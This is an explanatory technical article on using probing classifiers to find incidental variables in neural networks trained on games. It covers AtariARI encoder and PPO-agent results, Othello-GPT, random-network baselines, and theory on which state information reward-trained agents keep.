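# Probing game-playing networks for variables they were never trained on: AtariARI, Othello-GPT and the limits of probes

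## What a probe is, and when a variable counts as incidental

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a chosen variable from a neural network's internal activity. The network itself was trained for a different task, such as earning points in a video game or continuing a list of board-game moves. If the probe predicts the variable well on examples it wasn't trained on, that activity carries information about the variable, even though nobody trained the network to report it.

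Games suit probing because the true state of play is always available for comparison. Atari 2600 games store variables such as the position of a ball or the time on a clock in 128 bytes of memory. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) worked out which bytes hold which variables in 22 games and published the result as the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, or AtariARI. In the board game Othello, a short program can reconstruct the board from the list of moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT, the type of network behind many language models, on such lists. They called it Othello-GPT and searched its activity for a representation of the board.

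Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a training objective reveals little about how a system meets it. Knowing an agent's reward therefore does not settle which facts about its surroundings it represents and acts on. Once researchers know that an internal feature drives behaviour, they can try to turn that feature off, which Beckmann and Queloz consider significant for AI safety.

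### From activations to a score

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The multipliers in those sums are the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss (a penalty for wrong answers) or raise a reward. The network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular input. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each produces 512 activations for every move in the game so far.

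*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes probing in terms of two models and two datasets. The original model *f* has its own training data, and *f*ₗ(*x*) denotes its activations at layer *l* for input *x*. The second dataset pairs inputs with the true values of some property *z*, and the probe *g* learns from it to map *f*ₗ(*x*) to *z*.

The original model's weights stay frozen while the probe trains, so the probe's errors change only the probe. Otherwise, training on the labels would teach the network the variable that the experiment is meant to detect. Anand and colleagues also ran the unfrozen version to estimate the best score their architecture could reach.

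A probe can also memorise its training examples, so it has to be scored on examples it did not train on. Li and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of their pairs of activations and board squares and reported errors on the other 20%. For each Atari variable, Anand and colleagues used 35,000 frames for training, 5,000 for deciding when to stop training and 10,000 for the final test, and no frame was in both the training and test sets.

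The linear probe is the simplest kind in common use. For a list of activations *x* it computes

softmax(*Wx*)

where *W* is a table of weights with one set for each possible answer. A square on the Othello board can be black, white or empty, so *W* holds 3 × 512 = 1,536 numbers. Multiplying *W* by *x* gives three weighted sums. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each sum and dividing by the total, and the most probable class is the probe's answer. Some versions add a constant to each sum.

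A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer. Li and colleagues used

softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*))

in which *W*₂ forms a set of intermediate sums, ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero, and *W*₁ combines what remains into the three class scores.

The middle step in a nonlinear probe lets it compute variables that the network itself does not. Suppose two activations, *a* and *b*, are each 0 or 1, and the probe must predict their "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum with a cut-off can do this, because if switching on either activation raises the sum, switching on both raises it further. But ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*) equals XOR in all four cases. A nonlinear probe could therefore score perfectly on a network that holds *a* and *b* separately and never combines them.

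Probing is older than its use on games. Belinkov traces it to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. The word "probe" in this sense goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, in which Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their probes predicted the network's own training labels, which were image classes, but they noted that a probe could be trained on any other label to test for information about any factor at any layer.

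### Three situations behind "never trained for"

An incidental variable is a fact about the environment that is not itself a training label or a term in the reward or loss. It may still help with the task, and what a successful probe can show depends on how much it helps.

A network may need an incidental variable to do its task. A legal move in Othello must trap at least one opposing disc between the new disc and another of the player's own, so which moves are legal depends on the colours on the board. Othello-GPT is given only the moves and is trained to predict the next one. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) contrasts this with AlphaZero, which was trained to win. The version of Othello-GPT in that paper was trained on games of random legal moves, so it had no strategy to learn. After training on such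 games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error on the ordinary test games was still only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result. A network this accurate must track the board or something nearly equivalent. If a probe finds the board in the network, that is directly relevant to how the network solves its task.

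Other variables are useful but replaceable. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on pictures in which shape and colour each predicted the correct label perfectly. After training, a linear probe could read colour almost without error from AlexNet, a standard image network, but shape was harder to read from some layers than before training. A failed probe for shape would show only that training had favoured colour. AlexNet can learn shape, since the same architecture did so when shape was the only guide to the label.

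Some variables have no bearing on the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help, because it never varied. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.9% for the same architecture trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information came from word embeddings that other researchers had trained earlier on other text. When random embeddings replaced them in a network trained on the full data, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The probe's success is therefore evidence about the input and earlier training, but it doesn't show that the network needs tense for its judgements.

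Whether a variable is incidental can depend on the training objective. A network trained to play Breakout needs the ball's position to move the paddle. A network trained only to tell neighbouring frames from distant ones could use the score display instead, if the score changes often enough.

### Visible and computed variables

A variable's distance from the input matters as much as its distance from the reward. A visible variable can be read off the current input, while a computed variable has to be worked out. Most of the variables AtariARI covers are visible, including the horizontal and vertical positions of the player, the enemies and the ball, the score, the clock and the number of lives.

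Othello's board contains both kinds of variable. Whether a square is occupied can be read almost directly from the input. A square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its name appears in the list of moves, and Li and colleagues note that a linear function of the input can determine this. To know a disc's colour, the network has to apply the flipping rule to the moves in order. For example, if Black opens on C5, the disc on D5 turns from white to black, and if White answers on C6, it turns white again. D5 itself never appears in the list of moves, because the four central squares hold discs from the start.

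For a visible variable, we need to find out whether training kept it or erased it. Hermann and Lampinen tested this by comparing trained classifiers with untrained copies. Training made the feature in the label easier for probes to predict wherever there was room for improvement. Features unrelated to the label became harder to predict, though probes still did better than chance.

For a computed variable, the main question is whether training built it, which Hermann and Lampinen also tested in a small experiment. They gave a five-layer network strings of 32 bits. One half of each string carried an easy feature that a weighted sum can extract, and the other half carried a hard one that requires an XOR. Both features predicted the label to some degree. Probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the label. They could read the hard feature reliably only when separate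 tests showed that the network was relying on it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Single bits from the unused half remained readable with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept information about the bits but had not combined them. One small network with 256 training examples is too little to support a general rule, but the result is a reason to take a readable computed variable more seriously than a readable visible one.

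### What an untrained network already passes on

Random weights scramble an input but preserve most of the information in it. If a layer computes many random weighted sums, two different inputs will almost always produce different activations, and another weighted sum can often undo enough of the mixing to recover a particular detail. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, but with many units enough information survives. Image networks also apply the same small filters at every position on the screen, so even with random weights a ball on the left produces activity on the left.

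Probes can do well even on networks that were never trained. Alain and Bengio put probes into an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits and found that the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers. In Anand and colleagues' tests on Atari games, probes on an untrained image network had a mean F1 score of 0.44 (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.14 for always guessing the most common value. Linear probes on a randomised Othello-GPT misjudged between 26.7% and 28.9% of squares, depending on the layer, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". Li and colleagues were not surprised, since some information about the moves survives even in a random network, and they treated the gap between the random and trained networks as the comparison that matters. The score of the same probe on the same architecture with untrained weights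 is called the random-network baseline.

A theorem limits what any network, trained or not, can add. Write *T* for the variable, *S* for the input and *R* for the representation that the network makes from *S*. The data-processing inequality states that

*I*(*T*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*)

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, no representation holds more information about a variable than its input does. Processing can lose information or rearrange it. For Othello the input already fixes the answer: as Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, observes, the board follows from the moves, so a perfect reader of the move list would score 100% with no network in between.

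Rearranging information can still make it much easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from it. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, they found that the error of a linear probe for the image class fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth, although no block can add information about the image.

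Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a representation contains exactly as much information about a variable as the input does, provided that no two inputs give exactly the same activations, which they consider a mild assumption. Researchers then learn nothing about the network by finding that the information is present, and they need a definition of how easy it is to extract. Anyone who claims that a variable is decodable therefore has to name the kind of probe.

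### Decodable, computed, used

Reports of successful probes tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

- The variable is decodable. A stated kind of probe predicts it from the activations, on held-out examples, better than a stated baseline. A probe score alone can establish this.
- The network computed it. Its trained weights worked the variable out, so that it is available in the activations in a form in which the input did not offer it. To support this, the same probe has to do clearly worse on the input and on an untrained network, and the probe must be too simple to have done the computation itself, which researchers check with control tasks such as random labels.
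- The network uses it. Changing the encoded variable, and nothing else, changes the output. Held-out accuracy cannot settle this, so researchers intervene on the activations while the network runs.

A network can use a variable that it did not have to compute, such as the position of a ball on the screen. It can also carry a variable without using it, as the sentence networks in Ravichander and colleagues' study did with tense. Some philosophers reserve the word "representation" for cases where the network uses the variable. On the accounts that Beckmann and Queloz draw on, an internal feature represents something only if it plays a causal part in the relevant behaviour and helps explain why the system succeeds at its task.

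## AtariARI: probing Atari encoders and agents for the game's state

Most of what matters in an Atari game is visible on the screen, so probing an Atari network mainly tests whether training kept that information in a readable form. Anand and colleagues built AtariARI to compare training methods on this. A network trained directly on the labels scored highest, and the best of the others had learned from video frames without rewards or labels. In 20 of 22 games, agents trained to play for reward scored below a network with random weights.

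### From console memory to labels

The Arcade Learning Environment, the emulator behind the benchmark, lets a program read the console's memory at every step but doesn't identify what the bytes mean. Anand and colleagues looked up the meanings in commented disassemblies, which are listings of a game's machine code with notes on what each part does. After verifying the variables, they wrote software that returns the labels with each frame, so anyone can get labelled data by running a game.

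AtariARI has 308 labels in five categories. Coordinates make up most of them: 39 for sprites that the player controls, 27 for small objects such as balls and missiles, and 124 for other sprites, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Another 49 track scores, clocks, lives and similar displays. The last 70 are specific to particular games, such as the room number in Montezuma's Revenge or whether a given pin is still standing in Bowling. (The categories add up to 309, because the published total counts one label fewer for Asteroids than its categories contain.)

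Pong has six labels: the heights of the two paddles, the ball's two coordinates and the two players' scores. Breakout has 35, including 31 miscellaneous ones such as whether a particular block remains. A game's overall probing score is an average over categories, so those 31 labels together count only as much as the position of the paddle.

### Learning from consecutive frames

Anand and colleagues also introduced a training method called Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax (ST-DIM). Given one frame, the network learns to pick the next frame from a batch of candidates. Such methods are called contrastive because the network learns by telling true pairs from false ones.

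An encoder φ turns a frame *x* into a list of 256 numbers, φ(*x*). To judge whether a candidate *y* follows *x*, ST-DIM computes the score

*f*(*x*, *y*) = φ(*x*)ᵀ *W* φ(*y*)

where *W* is a table of weights that the method learns along with the encoder. The score is bilinear, which means that it is a weighted sum of the numbers in φ(*x*) for any fixed *y*, and a weighted sum of the numbers in φ(*y*) for any fixed *x*. For a batch of *N* true pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), training maximises a quantity known as InfoNCE:

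Σᵢ log [ exp *f*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp *f*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) ]

The fraction is a softmax that gives the probability, according to the scores, that *y*ᵢ rather than another frame in the batch follows *x*ᵢ. With 64 pairs, an encoder that does not distinguish the candidates gives each a probability of 1/64, so each term of the sum is log(1/64), or about −4.2. A perfect encoder would bring every term close to 0. Raising the sum raises a lower bound on the mutual information between consecutive frames.

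Whole frames leave an easy way out. If the screen shows a clock, the time alone may separate the true successor from the other candidates, and the encoder need not represent anything else. ST-DIM closes off this shortcut by also matching patches. An intermediate layer of the encoder produces local features φₘ,ₙ(*x*) for each position (*m*, *n*), and each of them depends on only about one sixteenth of the frame. One part of the loss compares the whole frame at time *t* with each patch at time *t* + 1:

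φ(*x*ₜ)ᵀ *W*_g φₘ,ₙ(*x*ₜ₊₁)

The other part compares each patch with the patch in the same place one step later:

φₘ,ₙ(*x*ₜ)ᵀ *W*_l φₘ,ₙ(*x*ₜ₊₁)

Both scores go through the same softmax, and the loss sums the results over all positions. A clock at the edge of the screen doesn't help the encoder recognise a patch from the middle, so the encoder also has to represent what changes in the middle.

Because its score is bilinear, ST-DIM can only do well if weighted sums of one frame's features predict the features of the next. Anand and colleagues chose this score partly because it forces the encoder to learn linearly predictable features, and they then graded the encoders with linear probes. The loss doesn't use the memory bytes that the probes predict, but the bilinear score still imposes a constraint that favours linear readout. Training on reward imposes no such constraint on how an encoder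 represents the ball's position.

### What the encoders kept

All the encoders in the comparison had the same convolutional architecture and produced 256 features from a single greyscale frame. Anand and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each labelled variable. Each variable was a byte, which has 256 possible values, so each probe was a 256-way classifier with 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights.

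They first removed variables whose entropy, a measure of unpredictability, was below 0.6. This threshold removes a variable that has one value in 90% of frames and another in the remaining 10%, but keeps one that is split evenly between two values. Without this step, a probe could score well on many variables by always predicting each one's most common value.

ST-DIM was compared with three other self-supervised methods. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each frame and reconstruct it. The pixel-prediction network generates the next frame. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) matches the present with a future time step, as ST-DIM does, but without comparing patches in this way. In the supervised network, the encoder was not frozen and was trained on the labels along with the probes. The table gives mean F1 scores on frames from random play.

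| Encoder | All categories | Small objects | Player's sprite | Other sprites | Scores, clocks, lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Untrained network | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| VAE | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Pixel prediction | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| CPC | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
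| Supervised | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

ST-DIM's lead over pixel prediction is largest for small objects. A ball covers only a few of the 33,600 pixels in a frame, so a network trained to reproduce the whole frame can leave it out with little added error. But pixel prediction did better than ST-DIM in River Raid (0.41 against 0.36), and CPC did better in Berzerk (0.56 against 0.53).

On average, probes on the VAE scored lower than probes on the untrained network. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, they scored 0.01, no better than the majority guess, compared with 0.50 for the untrained network. A variant of ST-DIM had an even lower mean F1, 0.26, after learning to tell one game's frames from another's, which can be done from the scenery alone. Training can therefore make visible variables much harder to read even when it doesn't involve reward.

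### The clock in Boxing

The screen in Boxing shows two boxers from above, their scores and a clock that counts down the round. An encoder can satisfy its training objective by tracking the clock and learn little about where the boxers are. Probes on CPC read the clock with an F1 of 0.79 but scored between 0.04 and 0.19 on the boxers' four coordinates. Anand and colleagues saw the same pattern in a version of ST-DIM without patches, where probes scored 0.81 on the clock and at most 0.17 on the coordinates. Probes on full ST-DIM scored 0.92 on the clock and between 0.37 and 0.56 on the coordinates.

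Pixel prediction showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.27 on the clock and between 0.42 and 0.54 on the coordinates, where it was slightly better on average than ST-DIM. The boxers take up many pixels, so drawing them in the wrong place causes a large prediction error. The clock changes constantly, which makes it useful for identifying a frame, but it takes up so few pixels that drawing it wrong adds little error.

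CPC scored low on the boxers because its objective did little to make it encode them. The architecture wasn't the limit, since the same encoder averaged 0.83 on Boxing when it trained on the labels. Training on reward may also do little to make agents encode some state variables, since the reward might depend on only a few features of the screen, or on object relations that are never stored in memory as a byte.

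### Agents trained on reward

In an appendix, Anand and colleagues probed agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely in small, controlled steps. The agents used the same encoder as the other networks, with one linear layer on top to choose the action and another to estimate future reward. Each agent trained on its game for 50 million frames, then played it to generate frames for the probes, taking a random action 20% of the time to add variety.

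The agents' features had a mean F1 of 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network and 0.11 for the majority guess on the same frames. Their F1 was lower than the untrained network's in 20 games, equal in Asteroids and higher only in Tennis. ST-DIM averaged 0.62 on data collected this way. The table shows some of the games, with the reward each agent earned.

| Game | Agent's mean reward | Majority guess | Untrained network | PPO agent |
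|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Venture | 0 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Private Eye | −10 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Mean of all 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Agents that played better did not necessarily have features that were easier to probe. The Pong agent won by 21 points, the largest possible margin, but the probes could read almost nothing from its features. The Tennis agent lost more points than it won, yet its features scored 0.66, above even the supervised network's 0.61. Anand and colleagues don't explain the Tennis result. They report one figure per game, with no spread across training runs, so the result could be peculiar to that agent.

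They describe the appendix as a first attempt and say its preliminary results need thorough testing on other policies and models. They also note that two earlier groups had argued that model-free agents, which learn to act without learning to predict their environment, have trouble encoding high-level facts about the state.

### Why the agents may have scored so low

Several of the agents had no reward to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to complete a long series of precise moves before scoring, and the PPO agent never scored. Excluding Tennis, four agents earned zero or negative reward, and on the published figures they fell short of the untrained network by an average of 0.35. The other 17 agents, which earned positive reward, fell short by an average of 0.09. Lack of reward therefore probably accounts for the largest gaps.

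One possible reason such an agent ends up worse than an untrained network, rather than equal to it, is that PPO keeps adjusting the weights even when no reward arrives. The layer that estimates future reward can then be perfectly accurate by always predicting zero, which requires no information from the screen. Anand and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it cannot account for the smaller but consistent shortfall among agents that did learn to play.

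For those agents, training may have erased information that they didn't need to earn reward. The VAE and the scenery-matching variant of ST-DIM show that this kind of encoder can lose variables during training, and the classifiers that Hermann and Lampinen trained on shape and colour also lost some of the features that weren't needed to predict their labels. In Pong, a player mostly needs to know whether the ball is heading above or below the paddle. A network could keep that relation and discard both absolute heights, and then no probe could recover them. This is an inference from how the game works, and Anand and colleagues did not look for such relations in the features.

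A Pong agent might also track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes how to expose such shortcuts by editing the game's memory. In one variant, LazyEnemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, so its paddle no longer indicates where the ball is going. This kind of shortcut would explain a poor score for the ball but not for the opponent's paddle. Pong's six labels fall into four categories, and the opponent's paddle is the only label in one of them. Because the average across categories was 0.09, the paddle's score cannot have been above about 0.38.

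The information could also be present in a form that a linear probe can't recover. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed DIAMOND, a network that simulates Atari games by generating future frames. In one of its later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout had an *R*² of −0.27, while a probe with hidden layers reached 0.91 on the same activations. *R*² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. DIAMOND did not train on reward, so we can't infer from this what the PPO agents encoded. But it does show that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is missing, and Anand and colleagues used only linear probes on their agents.

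The scoring method also makes the result harder to interpret. A probe's prediction counted as correct only if it matched the exact value of a byte. If the ball is at 100, a prediction of 101 is scored as just as wrong as 200, although an agent can return the ball without knowing its position to the pixel. The untrained network was scored the same way, so strict scoring alone can't explain why it did better. Strict scoring could explain the difference if training on reward made the encoding of positions coarser, for instance by grouping together ball positions that call for the same move. A regression probe, which gives credit for near misses, would help to check this.

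*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) makes low probe scores in Pong even harder to interpret. Norton froze the convolutional layers of an Atari network at random weights and used PPO to train only the layers above them. Three agents trained the same way averaged 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7 points in Pong. They relied on only 5, 7 and 11 of the 64 units in the first trained layer, and when Norton switched those units off, all three lost by 21 points. So random convolutional features contain enough information for expert play, even though linear probes on the untrained network in AtariARI scored only 0.10 on Pong.

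The two networks differ in that Norton's agents saw four frames at a time and their trained layers received 3,136 convolutional features, while the AtariARI probes received 256. Still, a near-zero F1 in Pong evidently doesn't mean that the ball's position is unavailable to later layers. Breakout was a harder test for random features. In a version of the game that sometimes repeats the player's last action, three agents trained for those conditions with frozen layers averaged between 49 and 63 points, while an agent that trained all its layers averaged 298.

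Another possible flaw is the source of the frames. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) points out that the score of a probe trained on an agent's own play depends both on what the features encode and on how few states the agent visits, so it also trains probes on random play. In AtariARI the untrained network's score dropped from 0.44 on random play to 0.38 on the PPO agents' play, so the choice of frames does matter. But AtariARI compared the agents and the untrained network on the same frames, so the frames alone can't have produced the gap between them.

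### Later probes of Atari networks

The closest follow-up supports only part of the negative result. In *Reasoning-Modulated Representations* (2021), Veličković, Bošnjak and colleagues probed Agent57, a DeepMind reinforcement-learning agent, on 24 Atari games. They collected frames with the agent's 32 policies to imitate human players of varying skill, because random play may never reach important parts of a game. Their linear probes predicted individual bits of memory rather than whole bytes. This is easier in some cases but not all, since going from 127 to 128 changes all eight bits of a byte.

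Agent57's features had a lower mean F1 than those of C-SWM, a self-supervised contrastive encoder, in all 24 games. The averages over all games were 0.53 for Agent57 and 0.70 for C-SWM. In Pong the scores were 0.39 and 0.75, and in Freeway 0.42 and 0.91. The difference was negligible only in Berzerk. Veličković and colleagues suggest the likely reason is that training on reward leads an agent to capture what it can control and filter out the background, but they didn't test this separately.

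Agent57 had its highest F1 score, 0.74, on Montezuma's Revenge, where the PPO agent had its lowest. This fits the idea that a lack of reward ruined the PPO agent's features, provided that Agent57 did find rewards in the game. The two F1 scales differ too much to compare the numbers directly.

However, Veličković and colleagues did not compare Agent57 with an untrained network. Their results support the claim that the game's state is easier to read from self-supervised encoders than from agents trained on reward, but they don't show whether training on reward made it harder to read than it is in a network with random weights. The sizes of the representations also complicate the comparison. Anand and colleagues limited every encoder to 256 features, but the probes on C-SWM could use 128 × 64 = 8,192 numbers per frame, and a linear probe can fit its targets more closely when it has more inputs.

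Most later work with AtariARI has stayed with self-supervised encoders. *State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas* (2023) and *Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations in State Representation Learning* (2024) both tested new encoders on 19 of the games, using frames from random play. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (Meng, Goodwin and colleagues, 2023) made the task harder by hiding 40% of each frame behind random noise. ST-DIM trained on complete frames had a mean F1 over 20 games of 0.34 on the masked frames, down from 0.70 on complete ones. Training it with one frame of each pair masked raised the score on masked frames to 0.64.

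The supervised network scored 0.33 on the masked frames, about half the score of the self-supervised encoder with the same architecture. So the supervised score, which Anand and colleagues treated as a best case, is not an upper limit on what a probe can read. Meng and colleagues suggest that the supervised network did badly because its weights lacked a good starting point.

Work from 2026 has extended Atari probing to networks that predict the game. Besides DIAMOND, Zhang probed IRIS, which turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the tokens that come next. In Pong, linear probes read the ball's position from both networks with an *R*² of at least 0.97. In Breakout, they reached at most 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position and 0.58 for its vertical position. Probes of IRIS's frame encoder already reached 0.83 for the horizontal position, so the large prediction network behind it added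 very little.

Zhang's untrained baseline is somewhat suspect. Its *R*² was about −1.2 for every variable in Breakout, including the score and the paddle's position, which a linear probe could recover almost perfectly from the raw pixels. Untrained networks did much better than chance in AtariARI. A result this far below zero suggests that the baseline probes overfitted their training data, so the trained networks' advantage may be smaller than it looks. In any case, IRIS and DIAMOND learned to predict frames, so their results belong with those of the self-supervised encoders and don't overturn the PPO result.

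The comparison between reward-trained agents and untrained networks therefore still appears to rest on the 2019 appendix. Repeating it with several training runs per game, nonlinear probes and a score that gives partial credit for near misses would distinguish between most of the explanations above.

It is also unclear how much a high AtariARI score helps an agent play. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the memory labels with two targets available in almost any environment. One linear probe predicts whether a frame brings a reward, and another predicts which action an expert agent would take. They then trained agents on top of the encoders and checked whether encoders with better probe scores also led to better play.

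On the four games that their study shared with AtariARI, the rank correlation between probe score and playing performance was 0.78 for the reward probe and 0.53 for AtariARI's labels. A correlation of 1 would mean both measures put the encoders in the same order. The result for AtariARI narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058), and with four games and a small set of encoders, neither figure is precise. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the reward and action probes as its examples of linear probing. These probes take less work to set up than memory labels and are easier to apply to other games, but neither can show whether an agent encodes the ball's position.

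## What agents trained on reward keep: navigation, Sokoban and AlphaZero

An agent trained on reward needs to tell two situations apart only if the difference affects what it should do or how much reward it can get. The PPO agents in AtariARI, whose features mostly scored below an untrained network's, may have lost information that affects neither. But probes can recover information about walls from agents that navigate houses, future moves from agents that solve Sokoban puzzles, and king safety from agents that play chess. This information is useful for each agent's task, though none of it is a term in the reward.

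### Which states an agent can merge

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process. In state *s* the agent takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) and moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay.

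Two states are bisimilar if swapping one for the other would make no difference to present or future reward. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, give the formal conditions. States *s* and *t* are bisimilar if, for every action *a* and every group *C* of bisimilar states,

*r*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*t*, *a*) and *P*(*s*, *a*, *C*) = *P*(*t*, *a*, *C*)

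where *P*(*s*, *a*, *C*) is the total probability of landing anywhere in *C*.

In a simple game, a ball is about to land in one of three columns, and the background is red or blue. The agent moves its paddle to a column and earns 1 point if it catches the ball. A new ball and background then appear at random, with probability 1/3 for each column. The game has six states. For any given column, the red and blue states give the same reward for every action and the same probabilities for the next column, so they are bisimilar and the six states merge into three. States with different columns can't merge, because the move that catches the ball in one misses it in the other.

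Two networks can play this game perfectly but encode different variables. The first encodes only the column. The second also encodes the colour, but gives it no weight when choosing an action. A probe for the colour would score 50% on the first network and 100% on the second. Both networks earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either, and an optimal agent may keep the colour or drop it.

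A network that only estimates the value of the current state needs neither variable, because a perfect player can expect the same discounted total from every state. If γ is 0.9, that total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. A network that estimates the value of each action does need the column, because the right move is worth 10 points and a wrong one 9.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply similar reasoning to agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. A model here consists of predicted rewards and predicted transitions. Planning repeatedly updates an estimate *v* of how good each state is, using the Bellman operator for a policy π:

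*T*_π *v*(*s*) = E[ *r*(*s*, *A*) + γ *v*(*S*′) ]

The expectation E averages over the actions *A* that π might take and the states *S*′ that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions *v* if they produce the same updates for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets.

In the catching game, a model could predict the ball correctly but always predict a red background. Its updates would still match the true model's for any *v* that depends only on the column. The transition model has 90 free probabilities, five for each of the 18 pairs of state and action. Matching the updates for every policy and every such *v* fixes only 36 of them. The other 54 describe how the backgrounds change, and the model can get them all wrong without changing these updates.

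Adding policies or functions shrinks the set of equivalent models. For example, a function that scores red and blue backgrounds differently would rule out the model that always predicts red. Including every policy and every function leaves only the true model. Since the true model belongs to all of these sets, value equivalence allows an agent to ignore the background colour but does not require it to. Grimm and colleagues recommend ignoring such details because models have limited capacity, and *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also counts the ability to disregard what is unrelated to the task as an advantage of these models. A network with spare capacity has less to gain from ignoring these details.

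### When an agent needs a model of everything

The agent didn't need the colour because it had only one task. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to pursue enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which is more than a representation of the current state.

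The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and rules that don't change over time. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal as part of its input and follows a deterministic policy. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent.

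Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can recover each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent that handles goals with up to 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is optimal, and at most 0.2 if it succeeds only a quarter as often as an optimal agent. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the transition has a probability of 0.01, the bound for the optimal agent is about 0.02, which is larger than the probability itself, so the guarantee can hold even if the agent hasn't learned that the event is possible.

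The proof gives the agent goals of the form "achieve A or achieve B", where it can't pursue both. A competent agent must choose the option more likely to succeed, so its choice reveals which one that is. A series of such choices narrows down the probability of a single transition.

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the next step need no world model. Such an agent can be optimal for all immediate goals even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average over long sequences.

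This theorem is compatible with value equivalence because its goals can involve any state, including the colour of the background, so every variable is relevant to at least one goal. The theorem doesn't cover an Atari agent with one fixed reward or a navigation agent that can't see its surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to environments that the agent sees only in part.

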